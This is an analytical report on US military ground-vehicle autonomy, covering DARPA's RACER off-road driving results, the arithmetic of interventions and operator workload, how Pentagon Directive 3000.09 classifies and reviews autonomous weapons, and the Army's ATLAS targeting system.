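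The steering software then has to predict how the vehicle will respond, which depends on the ground, the speed and the load. The programme's manager told Janes that when a DARPA vehicle first towed a trailer, engineers had to change its control settings to keep the trailer from flipping over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* tested steering and speed control almost in isolation. The researchers gave the vehicle information about the terrain and obstacles in advance and kept a safety driver aboard, so their results provide little evidence of how well a vehicle can find obstacles for itself.

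When the software cannot find an acceptable path, the vehicle can stop and call an operator, but it won't do so if the software fails to detect the problem. In a hardware test, Triest and colleagues sent a full-size all-terrain vehicle round a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, with traffic cones among the obstacles. The training data had contained no cones, and one version of the software planned a path straight through them. A safety operator had orders to step in only if a collision looked imminent or the vehicle had stopped making progress.

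Four versions of the software averaged 4.3 to 5.2 metres per second, or 10 to 12 miles per hour, and each needed one to four interventions. The paper's summary claims up to 80 percent fewer navigation errors, but that figure seems to count one collision twice, since the paper already counts collisions as interventions. Interventions fell from four to one, or 75 percent. Even that drop could be luck, because if two versions were equally good, five interventions would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

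### From the Grand Challenges to RACER

DARPA's first public test of off-road self-driving was a race in March 2004 with a prize of $1 million. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) gives the course as 240 kilometres between Las Vegas and Los Angeles. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went the farthest, a little over seven miles.

DARPA doubled the prize for its October 2005 race, in which 23 vehicles started the 132-mile course and five finished. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, averaging about 19 miles per hour. Its software estimated the probability that the ground ahead was passable and learned from examples to recognise drivable surfaces. Later systems developed both methods further.

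The race was easier in one important way than crossing open country, because the vehicles did not have to find a route. DARPA gave each team a file of closely spaced GPS points shortly before the start, and much of the course followed desert roads and tracks. The vehicles still had to stay on the route and avoid obstacles.

DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which began in 2021, set the harder task. DARPA's *RACER* describes the minimum goal as matching a human driver's speed off road. AFCEA reported that Stuart Young, the programme's manager, based the speed target on the M1 Abrams tank, which he estimated averages about 28 kilometres per hour (17 miles per hour). For the first phase, DARPA asked for an average of 18 kilometres per hour and no more than one intervention every 2 kilometres. It gave the research teams identical vehicles so that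 differences in performance would come from the software.

| Experiment | Place | Runs | Length of each run | Total distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | More than 40 | About 2 miles | Not given | About 20 mph |
| March 2023 | Fort Irwin, California | More than 55 | About 4 to 11 miles | 246 miles | About 25 mph |
| Late 2023 | Army training areas in Texas | More than 30 | 3 to 10 miles | More than 150 miles | 30 mph |

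The 2022 figures come from Army Technology. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) gives the March 2023 figures, from the first runs with nobody aboard and a safety operator following in another vehicle. The vehicles covered the 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course, averaging 10 miles per hour. That was almost twice the speed DARPA had given for earlier systems, but well below the tank's speed and about half of Stanley's on its easier route.

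The Texas experiment better tested whether the software could handle unfamiliar ground, because the teams had never driven there, had no sensor data from the area and got no practice runs, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). DARPA reported that the vehicles performed as well at night as by day. It also drove a 12-ton tracked vehicle more than 30 miles, but in a simpler mode that followed a set route.

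DARPA said the 2023 teams needed less interaction with their vehicles as speeds rose, but neither announcement gives the number of interventions. This is the most important missing figure, because a vehicle that drives at 25 miles per hour could still need to stop for help every mile.

### Results since 2025

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the latest demonstrations, in which soldiers used RACER vehicles. In October 2025, Army engineers used the heavy version to practise clearing a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers at the Army's National Training Center sent the vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle. DARPA says the vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention", but gives no distances, speeds or intervention counts for these trials, which makes it harder to judge how well they drove. Young said that developers could retrain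 the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks.

DARPA described RACER as ending in January 2026, but it demonstrated four of the vehicles together at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on October 15. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish report based on an Army article, says an operator could set a route by marking a grid over a passable corridor, which the vehicles then drove using their own sensors. They searched for simulated enemies by themselves, and a person approved the one simulated shot.

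According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the vehicles now drive off road at least as fast as any human could. That is DARPA's stated goal for the programme, but the article gives no measured speeds to show they have reached it. DARPA planned another test, with serving soldiers, for December 2026.

Company demonstrations are even harder to judge. In November 2026, Overland AI, a firm that grew out of the University of Washington's RACER research, showed a self-driving six-wheeled vehicle that it said had crossed rough ground with a heavy load. Chip.pl noted that the company did not disclose the load's weight, the route's length or whether a safety operator was standing by.

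*AlphaTruck* gives a target speed of 6 to 10 metres per second (13 to 22 miles per hour) for a one-fifth-scale truck that does all its computing on board. But a combat vehicle is far heavier and would cost much more to crash.

### The Army's own software

The Army also wrote its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel. The Army's head of ground vehicle robotics described the kernel in Mobility Engineering's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise* as a library of modular software that engineers could adapt to different vehicles. In principle, the Army could improve one module, such as the path planner, and use it on every robot without buying a separate system for each.

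The Army spent years on the kernel and later renamed it the Army Robotic Common Software. Delays and doubts about whether it would work for programmes such as the Robotic Combat Vehicle mounted, according to Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025). Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the Army's office for rapid development, said the Army wanted "the best of industry" because it would need those companies in the long run. He was negotiating a contract for a company to put commercial software into two platoons of existing robots, which soldiers were to use at the National Training Center in late 2026.

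The Army and the Defense Innovation Unit had already chosen eight firms to work on software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Defense Daily's *Army, DIU Tap Eight Firms To Work On Autonomy Software* lists four for navigation: Forterra, Kodiak Robotics, Neya Systems and Overland AI. Anduril and Palantir were to work on the software architecture that would connect the parts, while Applied Intuition and Scale AI were to work on machine learning.

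Commercial companies can spread development costs over many customers and collect data from far more driving than the Army does. In *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, a report they wrote as graduate students at Harvard and MIT, Luber and Navas (2025) argue that the Pentagon should use commercial driving software by default. They note that software for highway trucks has also driven a military pickup, but they concede that off-road driving remains harder. Most of the commercial experience they cite comes from roads. Luber had worked for Anduril, one of the eight firms.

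The evidence supports the claim that the Army's software, the kernel, was late, but no public comparison shows whether its commercial replacements drive better on the same ground.

### How far a vehicle gets without help

A simple formula shows why the missing intervention counts matter. Suppose a vehicle needs help at random, once every D kilometres on average. Over a very short stretch of s kilometres, its chance of needing no help is about 1 − s/D. Multiplying the chances for all the stretches in a trip of L kilometres gives

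chance of finishing without help = exp(−L/D),

where exp is the exponential function. For a 40-kilometre trip with one intervention every 20 kilometres, the result is exp(−2), or about 14 percent.

| Average distance between interventions | 5 km trip | 15 km trip | 40 km trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 8% | 0.06% | Practically zero |
| 20 km | 78% | 47% | 14% |
| 100 km | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| 400 km | 99% | 96% | 90% |

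The first row matches DARPA's limit for the first phase of RACER. Young has said robots could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. A vehicle that only just met the first-phase limit would almost never complete such a trip on its own.

The formula assumes that a vehicle is equally likely to need help on every kilometre, but trouble clusters in mud, woods and ditches. Suppose half of all 40-kilometre routes are easy, with one intervention every 200 kilometres, and half are hard, with about one every 10.5. The average rate is still one every 20 kilometres, but the vehicle finishes 82 percent of the easy trips and 2 percent of the hard ones without help, or 42 percent overall. The 14 percent figure is too low for all the trips together and far too high for the hard ones, so a commander needs the rate for the terrain the vehicle will cross.

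Short tests also give a poor estimate of D. A vehicle that needs help every 13 kilometres on average would still finish a 40-kilometre test without help about one time in 20. The number of interventions also depends on the safety operator, since a nervous one steps in sooner. In war, an enemy can add obstacles that no test included.

An intervention need not end the mission. If the radio works, an operator can steer the vehicle past the obstacle and hand control back to the software. The formula gives the chance of success when no operator can intervene.

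### How many vehicles one operator can run

Rasch said he wanted "one operator controlling four robots with their payloads", instead of several operators for one robot. Whether that is possible depends on how long each vehicle can be left alone and how long it needs attention when it stops:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1.

If each vehicle can drive for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can handle five vehicles. While one drives, the operator has time to help the other four for a minute each. For one operator to handle Rasch's four robots, each must be able to drive alone for at least three times as long as an intervention takes.

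This is a much easier standard than finishing a trip without help. At 10 miles per hour, the average in the March 2023 experiment, a vehicle covers about 1.1 kilometres in four minutes. If it needed help that often, it would have about a 1 percent chance of completing 5 kilometres alone, but one soldier could still, in theory, run five such vehicles. Self-driving can therefore reduce the number of operators needed long before the vehicles can operate without radio links.

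The operator formula assumes that the vehicles stop in turn. Suppose instead that each of the five stops at random, once every four minutes of driving on average. During the minute the operator spends on one, each of the other four has a 78 percent chance of not stopping, by the same exponential formula. The chance that all four keep going is 37 percent, so 63 percent of the time at least one more vehicle stops and has to wait. Even if they stopped in turn, five vehicles would take up all the operator's time, leaving none to study a map, talk to a commander or rest.

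The intervention time has to include how long an operator needs to work out where the vehicle is and why it stopped. If that takes another 30 seconds, the formula gives 3.7, so one person can run only three vehicles. Payloads also add work for the operator. At Fort Knox, the lead vehicle stopped and waited for orders when it found a possible target, although nothing was wrong with its driving.

Vehicles in the same unit are also likely to need help at the same time. They run the same software over the same ground, so a ditch that stops one may stop all of them, and dust from the leader can blind those behind. An attack would require decisions about every vehicle at once. In the Army demonstration that Chen, Haas and colleagues reviewed, one soldier could manage only a single robot during an attack. Jamming can stop the operator from helping any of the vehicles, and adding operators would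 not solve that.

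## How the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons works

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons does not limit how much of its own driving a vehicle may do. The January 25, 2023 edition of the rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, excludes every unarmed platform, whether a person or software controls it.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. It applies only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that this leaves out police, border agencies and the CIA, which has used armed drones.

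The rule is less clear about early research. Its text covers the design and testing of weapons, but Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the rule does not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense interpreted such work to include laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Under that interpretation, the Army could test a gun that picks its own targets before any senior official approved it.

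The directive applies once a vehicle carries a weapon, but whether the vehicle drives itself doesn't affect how the Pentagon classifies the weapon. CSIS explained in 2022 that the policy considers a weapon autonomous based solely on whether it can select and engage targets by itself.

### Three kinds of weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

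In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide a missile to the target. The rule requires only that the operator decide which targets to engage.

An autonomous weapon can be quite simple. CSIS gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, scans for signals that match its library of enemy radars, and flies into the source. It does this with ordinary software and without a person's approval.

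The 2023 text added a definition of a "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. If a soldier orders a weapon to attack four tanks he has picked out at a crossroads, the software may select which of the four to hit first, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If he instead orders it to attack any tank of that model in the valley, the software selects which tanks to attack, and the weapon is autonomous. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, discusses the definition in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text. He calls it the text's most significant clarification, because people had long disagreed about what the phrase meant.

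The classification also depends on intention. A homing missile may hit the wrong vehicle if one drives into its view after launch. It still counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the selected target when its sensor switches on. By the same logic, a robot whose software is technically able to choose targets might not count as an autonomous weapon if it has no mode intended for that purpose. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it out of its exempt class.

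### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central standard is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator.

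The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. For example, a commander could study the intelligence on an area, conclude that the only radars there belong to enemy air defences, and launch a radar-hunting drone for two hours. That might satisfy the standard even if nobody ever sees the radar that the drone destroys.

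US policy does not require a human in the loop, according to CSIS, though many people believe it does. The colonel working on drone defences said in February 2021 that it did, but CSIS points out that the policy allowed what he thought was forbidden and exempted it from senior review. Two months later General Mike Murray, who ran the command responsible for modernising the Army, said that for lethal force against a person "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". He believed this was within existing policy, and Breaking Defense reported it as official policy, but CSIS replied that it was not.

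Critics of autonomous weapons have misread the directive too. Human Rights Watch called the 2012 edition the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the policy prohibited nothing and that its ten-year life was standard for Pentagon directives. She adds that some department leaders also treated the review as a barrier to developing such weapons at all.

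The directive does not require that a human always be in the loop, but official statements help sustain the belief that it does. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. That may accurately describe current practice. The same story reports that the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, allows for a future in which the speed of war requires "completely autonomous systems".

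### Testing, controls and ending an engagement

The directive's technical requirements apply even to weapons that need no senior review. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

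That requirement matters when a robot loses its link. Suppose a commander allows a gun to fire at drones above one supply depot for 20 minutes. If the gun cannot finish in that time, it must stop or request instructions. If the link is jammed, it cannot request them, so it must stop. But if the jamming begins in the fifth minute, the requirement alone does not stop the gun, because it is still within the commander's limits.

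Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. The directive's text does rule this out, but it sets no maximum duration or area, so a commander could authorise a weapon to operate over a large area for a long time.

Operators must be able to understand the controls. The display must clearly show the weapon's status, which actions the operator must take, and which the weapon will take by itself. The weapon must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have learned to use the weapon and exercise judgment over it. The people responsible for a weapon must be able to examine and explain its technology and data.

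The directive defines failure to include human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys and degraded communications. Designers must "minimize" the probability and consequences of failure. Under the 2023 text, this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The text gives no figure, but it makes the Pentagon's research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

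Testing continues after a weapon enters service. If engineers change its software, they must check that the change has not weakened the weapon's safety features and examine any new way the weapon can operate. For weapons that use AI, tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. These rules apply directly to target-recognition software, because developers retrain it as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

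### Who approves an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding.

| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Approves | Approves |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Approves | No vote |
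| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | No vote | Approves |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approves | Approves |

For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation stage. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. It excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so trials with soldiers like those at Fort Carson and Fort Hood would not count.

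Before development begins, the officials must verify seven things. The design must allow appropriate human judgment, keep engagements within the intended limits, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and protect against failures and tampering. The weapon must have a plan for realistic testing and, if it uses AI, a plan for following the Pentagon's ethical principles. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

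A weapon must pass seven more checks before fielding, most of which concern results instead of plans. The developers must have demonstrated that operators and commanders can exercise judgment with the actual controls and training. They must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Somebody must be monitoring for changes that could make the weapon fail, whether in the surroundings, the data or the way soldiers use it. The lawyers must have finished their full review.

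A working group with members from across the department supports the three officials, but it does not make the decision. It also advises any service that is unsure whether its weapon needs a review.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what officials reviewed. A robot approved to attack vehicles in open desert would probably need another review before the Army used it in a city, although the directive does not define "substantially".

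In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. The waiver covers the approvals and related checks, but not the separate requirements for human judgment and realistic testing.

### Weapons exempt from senior review

The directive exempts four classes of weapon from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use. The second is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment, as opposed to people), as some electronic jammers do. The other two are operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel, either to defend bases and crewed vehicles or to defend uncrewed vehicles.

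A weapon that protects a base or crewed vehicle is exempt from senior approval only if it provides local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. Scharre noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, lacks this condition. The vehicle only has to be "operationally deployed". The 2012 text required senior approval for putting a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle.

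Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending", because in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the robot that carries it. For example, if a robot dog carrying supplies and an automatic cannon for self-protection came close to enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior officials having approved the weapon. The cannon would officially be aimed at equipment, but the tanks would have people inside.

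The directive does not specify whether defending a robot means only shooting down a drone or missile that is heading for it, or also includes destroying a tank that might fire on it later. The service must document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and once before fielding, but the working group advises only on request. The Army would therefore be the first to decide how broadly the exemption applies to its own robots.

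Requiring an operator to supervise the weapon is a stronger limit, but on an uncrewed vehicle the supervisor depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam. Breaking Defense raised a similar problem with the wider exemption for bases, which since 2023 has allowed the supervisor and the weapon to be in different places. It concluded that the weapon could still fire if the network failed and nobody was on site. That might save lives in a missile attack, but it might also kill people if a fault set the weapon off, as happened with Patriot launchers in 2003.

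The directive's definitions support a stricter interpretation. The design of an operator-supervised weapon must let the operator stop an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", which the directive defines to include jamming and degraded communications. A gun that keeps choosing targets after its link has failed is arguably not operator-supervised, and so would lose the exemption. The directive does not address this case directly, and a lawyer for the Army could reply that the definition of an operator-supervised weapon concerns what the designers intended, not whether the operator can intervene at every moment.

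### Five vehicles and the flow chart

The directive contains a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first step is to determine whether an earlier review already covers the weapon or whether its users intend it to be only semi-autonomous. The next step is to check for the other exemptions. A weapon that meets none of these conditions goes to the senior officials. The table applies the chart to five vehicles.

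| Vehicle | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed bomb-disposal robot | Outside the directive | No |
| Unarmed self-driving supply truck | Outside the directive | No |
| Vehicle with a gun that a soldier aims and fires remotely | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same gun vehicle with self-driving and aided target recognition | Semi-autonomous | No, if an operator selects the targets |
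| The same gun vehicle, now picking its own targets | Autonomous | Yes, unless it qualifies for an exemption |

The flow chart doesn't apply to the bomb-disposal robot or the supply truck because neither carries a weapon. The directive would cover either one if the Army armed it, as the Army did when it turned a bomb-disposal robot into SWORDS.

It is somewhat unclear whether the remotely fired gun counts as semi-autonomous under the directive. If a soldier does all the aiming and firing, the gun is not even partly autonomous. But the directive's statement of purpose mentions remotely operated armed platforms, and Human Rights Watch treats remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons. The gun needs no senior review either way, but if it counts as semi-autonomous, it must meet the requirements for testing, controls and a legal review.

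Adding self-driving to the gun vehicle does not change the weapon's class under the directive. Adding aided target recognition, which detects and labels possible targets for the gunner, does not change it either, provided that the gunner still selects the targets. If the software marks three vehicles and the gunner chooses one, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the gunner instead tells the gun to fire at whatever the software marks over the next ten minutes, the software is selecting the targets and the weapon is autonomous. The directive does not specify how long a gunner must look before choosing, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous if the gunner accepts every suggestion within a second.

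When the vehicle picks its own targets, whether it needs senior review depends on what it shoots at. The rule bans none of the following uses. The vehicle is exempt from review if a soldier supervises it and it either fires only at drones attacking it or fires at a swarm of drones attacking a crewed vehicle as part of that vehicle's defences. If the Army sends it out to hunt enemy vehicles, it should need review, unless the Army relies on the broad reading of "defending". If it selects people as targets for lethal force, it always needs review unless the Deputy Secretary waives it.

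A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval unless the autonomous mode is itself exempt. The Army therefore could not give the gun an autonomous mode and avoid the review by promising to use that mode rarely. The same rule applies when engineers add autonomous targeting to an older weapon.

### What changed from the 2012 edition

The new edition of the directive keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon and the standard of appropriate human judgment from the text that the Department of Defense issued in 2012. The Pentagon's news service reported that the directive's core "remains unchanged" (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*), but the new edition also makes several changes that affect armed robots.

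| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robot loses communications | A semi-autonomous weapon must not select new targets by itself | No specific clause |
| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle | Needed senior review | Exempt if it attacks only equipment |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
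| Requesting a waiver | Three officials | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | Waiver clause does not mention it |

The clause on lost communications applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to make sure that if the link failed or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. It was the only part of the directive written specifically for armed robots under jamming, and it is missing from the 2023 text. Scharre's commentary does not mention its removal, but covers only the changes he considered most significant.

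Even without the clause, a weapon that begins choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it cannot use the 2023 text's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. It needs senior review unless it fits another exemption. The 2012 text had much the same effect, because it sent weapons that fell outside its conditions to senior review rather than forbidding them.

The clause's removal matters most for a robot that defends itself. One example is a robot whose gun a soldier controls by radio, but which fires automatically at approaching drones when the link fails. Under the 2012 rule, that design would have conflicted with an explicit clause and gone to senior review. Since 2023, the Army could claim the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, but the claim would depend on whether a soldier who has lost contact with the gun still counts as supervising it. An explicit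 clause would settle that question better than inferring the answer from two definitions.

The changes to waivers also weaken the process, though perhaps only slightly. The 2012 text listed three officials who "may request" a waiver, joined by "and", while the 2023 text lists four, joined by "or". Scharre infers that, in theory, one official can now request a waiver without the others' agreement. The new text also drops the old ban on waiving the legal review, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a waiver would not obviously remove them.

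Human Rights Watch also objects to the new definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 edition referred to force that "resulted in" damage to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the new one refers to force "against" them. The group fears that this leaves out indirect harm, such as when damaged infrastructure hurts civilians. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The group's fear seems overstated, because the definitions in both editions include unacceptable collateral damage.

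Some of the additions make the rule stricter. They include the limit on area, the requirement to consider risks to things that are not targets, and the monitoring of weapons in service. The two review stages went from 11 checks in total to 14. Scharre also welcomes the requirement to document exemptions, because the old text did not make programme managers consider whether their weapon needed a review.

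The Pentagon may soon replace the 2023 edition. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave it 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story.

### "Appropriate" judgment or "meaningful" control

Human Rights Watch complains that neither edition explains what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. It prefers the term "meaningful human control" and argues that "control" includes both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. By that definition, a commander who makes a careful decision in the morning but cannot stop the weapon at noon no longer has control, despite having exercised judgment.

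American officials reply that no single level of control suits every weapon. A US government paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The right level can depend on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and can even differ between functions of the same weapon. At a briefing in January 2023, an official told campaigners that the Pentagon had removed the word "control" from one clause partly because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment".

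The officials have a good argument against a single rule. A soldier has no time to approve a shot when a gun is defending a vehicle from a drone two seconds away, but often does when the gun is pointed at a person in a doorway. Requiring approval for every shot would make the anti-drone gun useless, while a single rule loose enough for that gun would also allow weapons to fire at people without approval, even when there was time to get it.

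This does not explain why the directive sets no minimum for particular uses, such as firing at people. The Pentagon could keep a flexible standard for most weapons and still require a person to select every human target. It already distinguishes between people and equipment when deciding which weapons are exempt.

The directive partly specifies who decides what human judgment is appropriate. If a weapon goes through senior review, the three approving officials must verify that it allows appropriate human judgment. If the weapon is exempt, the service that develops it is responsible for meeting the standard. The Army therefore decides what is appropriate for its own remote-controlled guns, including those with aided target recognition.

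Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" would not settle much by itself, since a designer could not tell from either word how many seconds a soldier needs or how many robots one soldier can supervise. The larger disagreement is over whether to ban some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants to ban those that target people or that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. It reports that more than 70 countries see a new treaty as necessary. The United States has opposed negotiating one and has proposed voluntary commitments instead. Under the directive, officials can approve any autonomous weapon they judge to be lawful and to meet the standards.

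### Reviews and waivers on the public record

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. CSIS wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon approved through it, and called this perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. But the lack of attempts could also mean that the services had not proposed any weapon that needed a review, or had kept their designs within the exemptions. Scharre adds that the 2012 text did not make clear how to start a review or whom to ask.

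The Pentagon became less open in 2023. When campaigners asked at the January briefing whether any weapon had gone through the review process, the official said he could not comment on individual weapons. In March, Kahn found no evidence that any review had taken place.

These statements do not rule out waivers. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement would also be true if a weapon that qualified for review had received a waiver instead.

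Congress has since required the Pentagon to report to the defense committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defense act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Lawmakers could therefore know of a review or waiver that the Pentagon has never announced to the public.

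## How the decision to fire is divided between soldier and machine

To hit a target with a gun, a person or machine must detect an object, identify it, choose it as a target, aim, approve the shot and fire. In an M1 Abrams, the Army's main tank, people do most of this by hand. The commander scans for threats, picks one and swings the turret towards it. The gunner puts the crosshairs on it, chooses between the cannon and the machine gun, enters the type of ammunition into the ballistic computer, measures the distance with a laser and fires. Another crewman loads the cannon. A well-trained crew can do all this in seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2020).

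The Pentagon's directive classifies a weapon only by whether a person or the software chooses the target. A gun that fired by itself after a soldier tapped a particular tank on a screen would be semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if the software chose the tank.

The table compares the Abrams with three other arrangements. ATLAS is an Army targeting system, and group approval is a scheme that Bruce Jette, then the Army's acquisition chief, described for a later version of ATLAS.

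| Step | Abrams tank | ATLAS | Group approval | Gun that picks its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew | Software and crew | Software | Software |
| Identify | Crew | Software labels, soldier judges | Software labels, person checks an image | Software |
| Choose | Commander | Soldier | Person confirms a list | Software |
| Aim | Crew, with a computer | Software | Software | Software |
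| Approve | Crew | Soldier, for each shot | Person, once for the whole list | Nobody |
| Fire | Gunner | Soldier | Software | Software |
| Class under the directive | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous, if the list names particular targets | Autonomous |

Aided target recognition covers the first two steps, which affect the choice even when a soldier makes it. A gunner who picks from five marked objects may never look at a sixth that the software missed, and may see a van differently once the software labels it a military vehicle.

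### The ATLAS notice and the reaction to it

Inside Defense reported that in February 2019 the Army asked companies for papers on the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS, and invited them to a meeting at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. In the notice, which Defense Daily quoted, the Army asked for "autonomous target acquisition technology". It wanted ground vehicles to find, identify and "engage" targets at least three times as fast as crews could by hand.

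The news site Quartz reported the notice on February 26 under the headline "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, said that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was "essentially the UN definition of lethal autonomy".

Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) blamed the alarm partly on military jargon. Most people take "engaging a target" to mean shooting at it, but the armed forces use "engage" for anything from destroying something to talking to a village elder. They also call a better gunsight a "lethality" upgrade. The general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre contacted the Army within hours of the notice appearing because he feared a "firestorm" of bad press.

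The Army then added a paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed in full. In it, the Army said that autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to the directive and that the notice did not change policy. It also promised to check all uses of AI in the programme against the Pentagon's "legal and ethical standards". According to Gizmodo, the Army left the original wording in place.

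The new paragraph relied on the directive's standard of human judgment, but did not mention that standard or promise that a soldier would approve each shot. Some reporters then overstated what the directive requires. BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* reported that the rules required a human finger on every trigger. Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) described a human veto over armed robots, with limited exceptions.

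Bob Stephan, the ATLAS project officer, said in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) that a soldier would have to press a palm switch before the gun could fire. Unless the soldier pressed it, the firing pin would never reach the weapon. This is a firmer commitment than the one in the notice, and it is stricter than the directive requires.

Russell replied that the Army could easily remove the approval step later. Breaking Defense agreed that this was physically possible, since engineers could rig a motor to press the palm switch that stops the software from firing the gun as built.

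### What the soldier does with ATLAS

By October 2020 the Army had a working version at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. Infrared cameras fed video to the software, which displayed close-up pictures of possible targets on a touchscreen. The user switched off the safety and tapped a picture, and an uncrewed turret 20 yards away swung its 50-millimetre cannon towards the target. The software selected a burst of shells that would explode among infantry, and recommended a single armour-piercing round for a vehicle.

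Forty-four soldiers had tried the system since August, but none had fired live ammunition. The Army wanted their opinion of the controls and planned to fire the gun within about a month. Engineers also planned software to rank the targets by threat. The ranking would be a recommendation, and the soldier could still pick another target.

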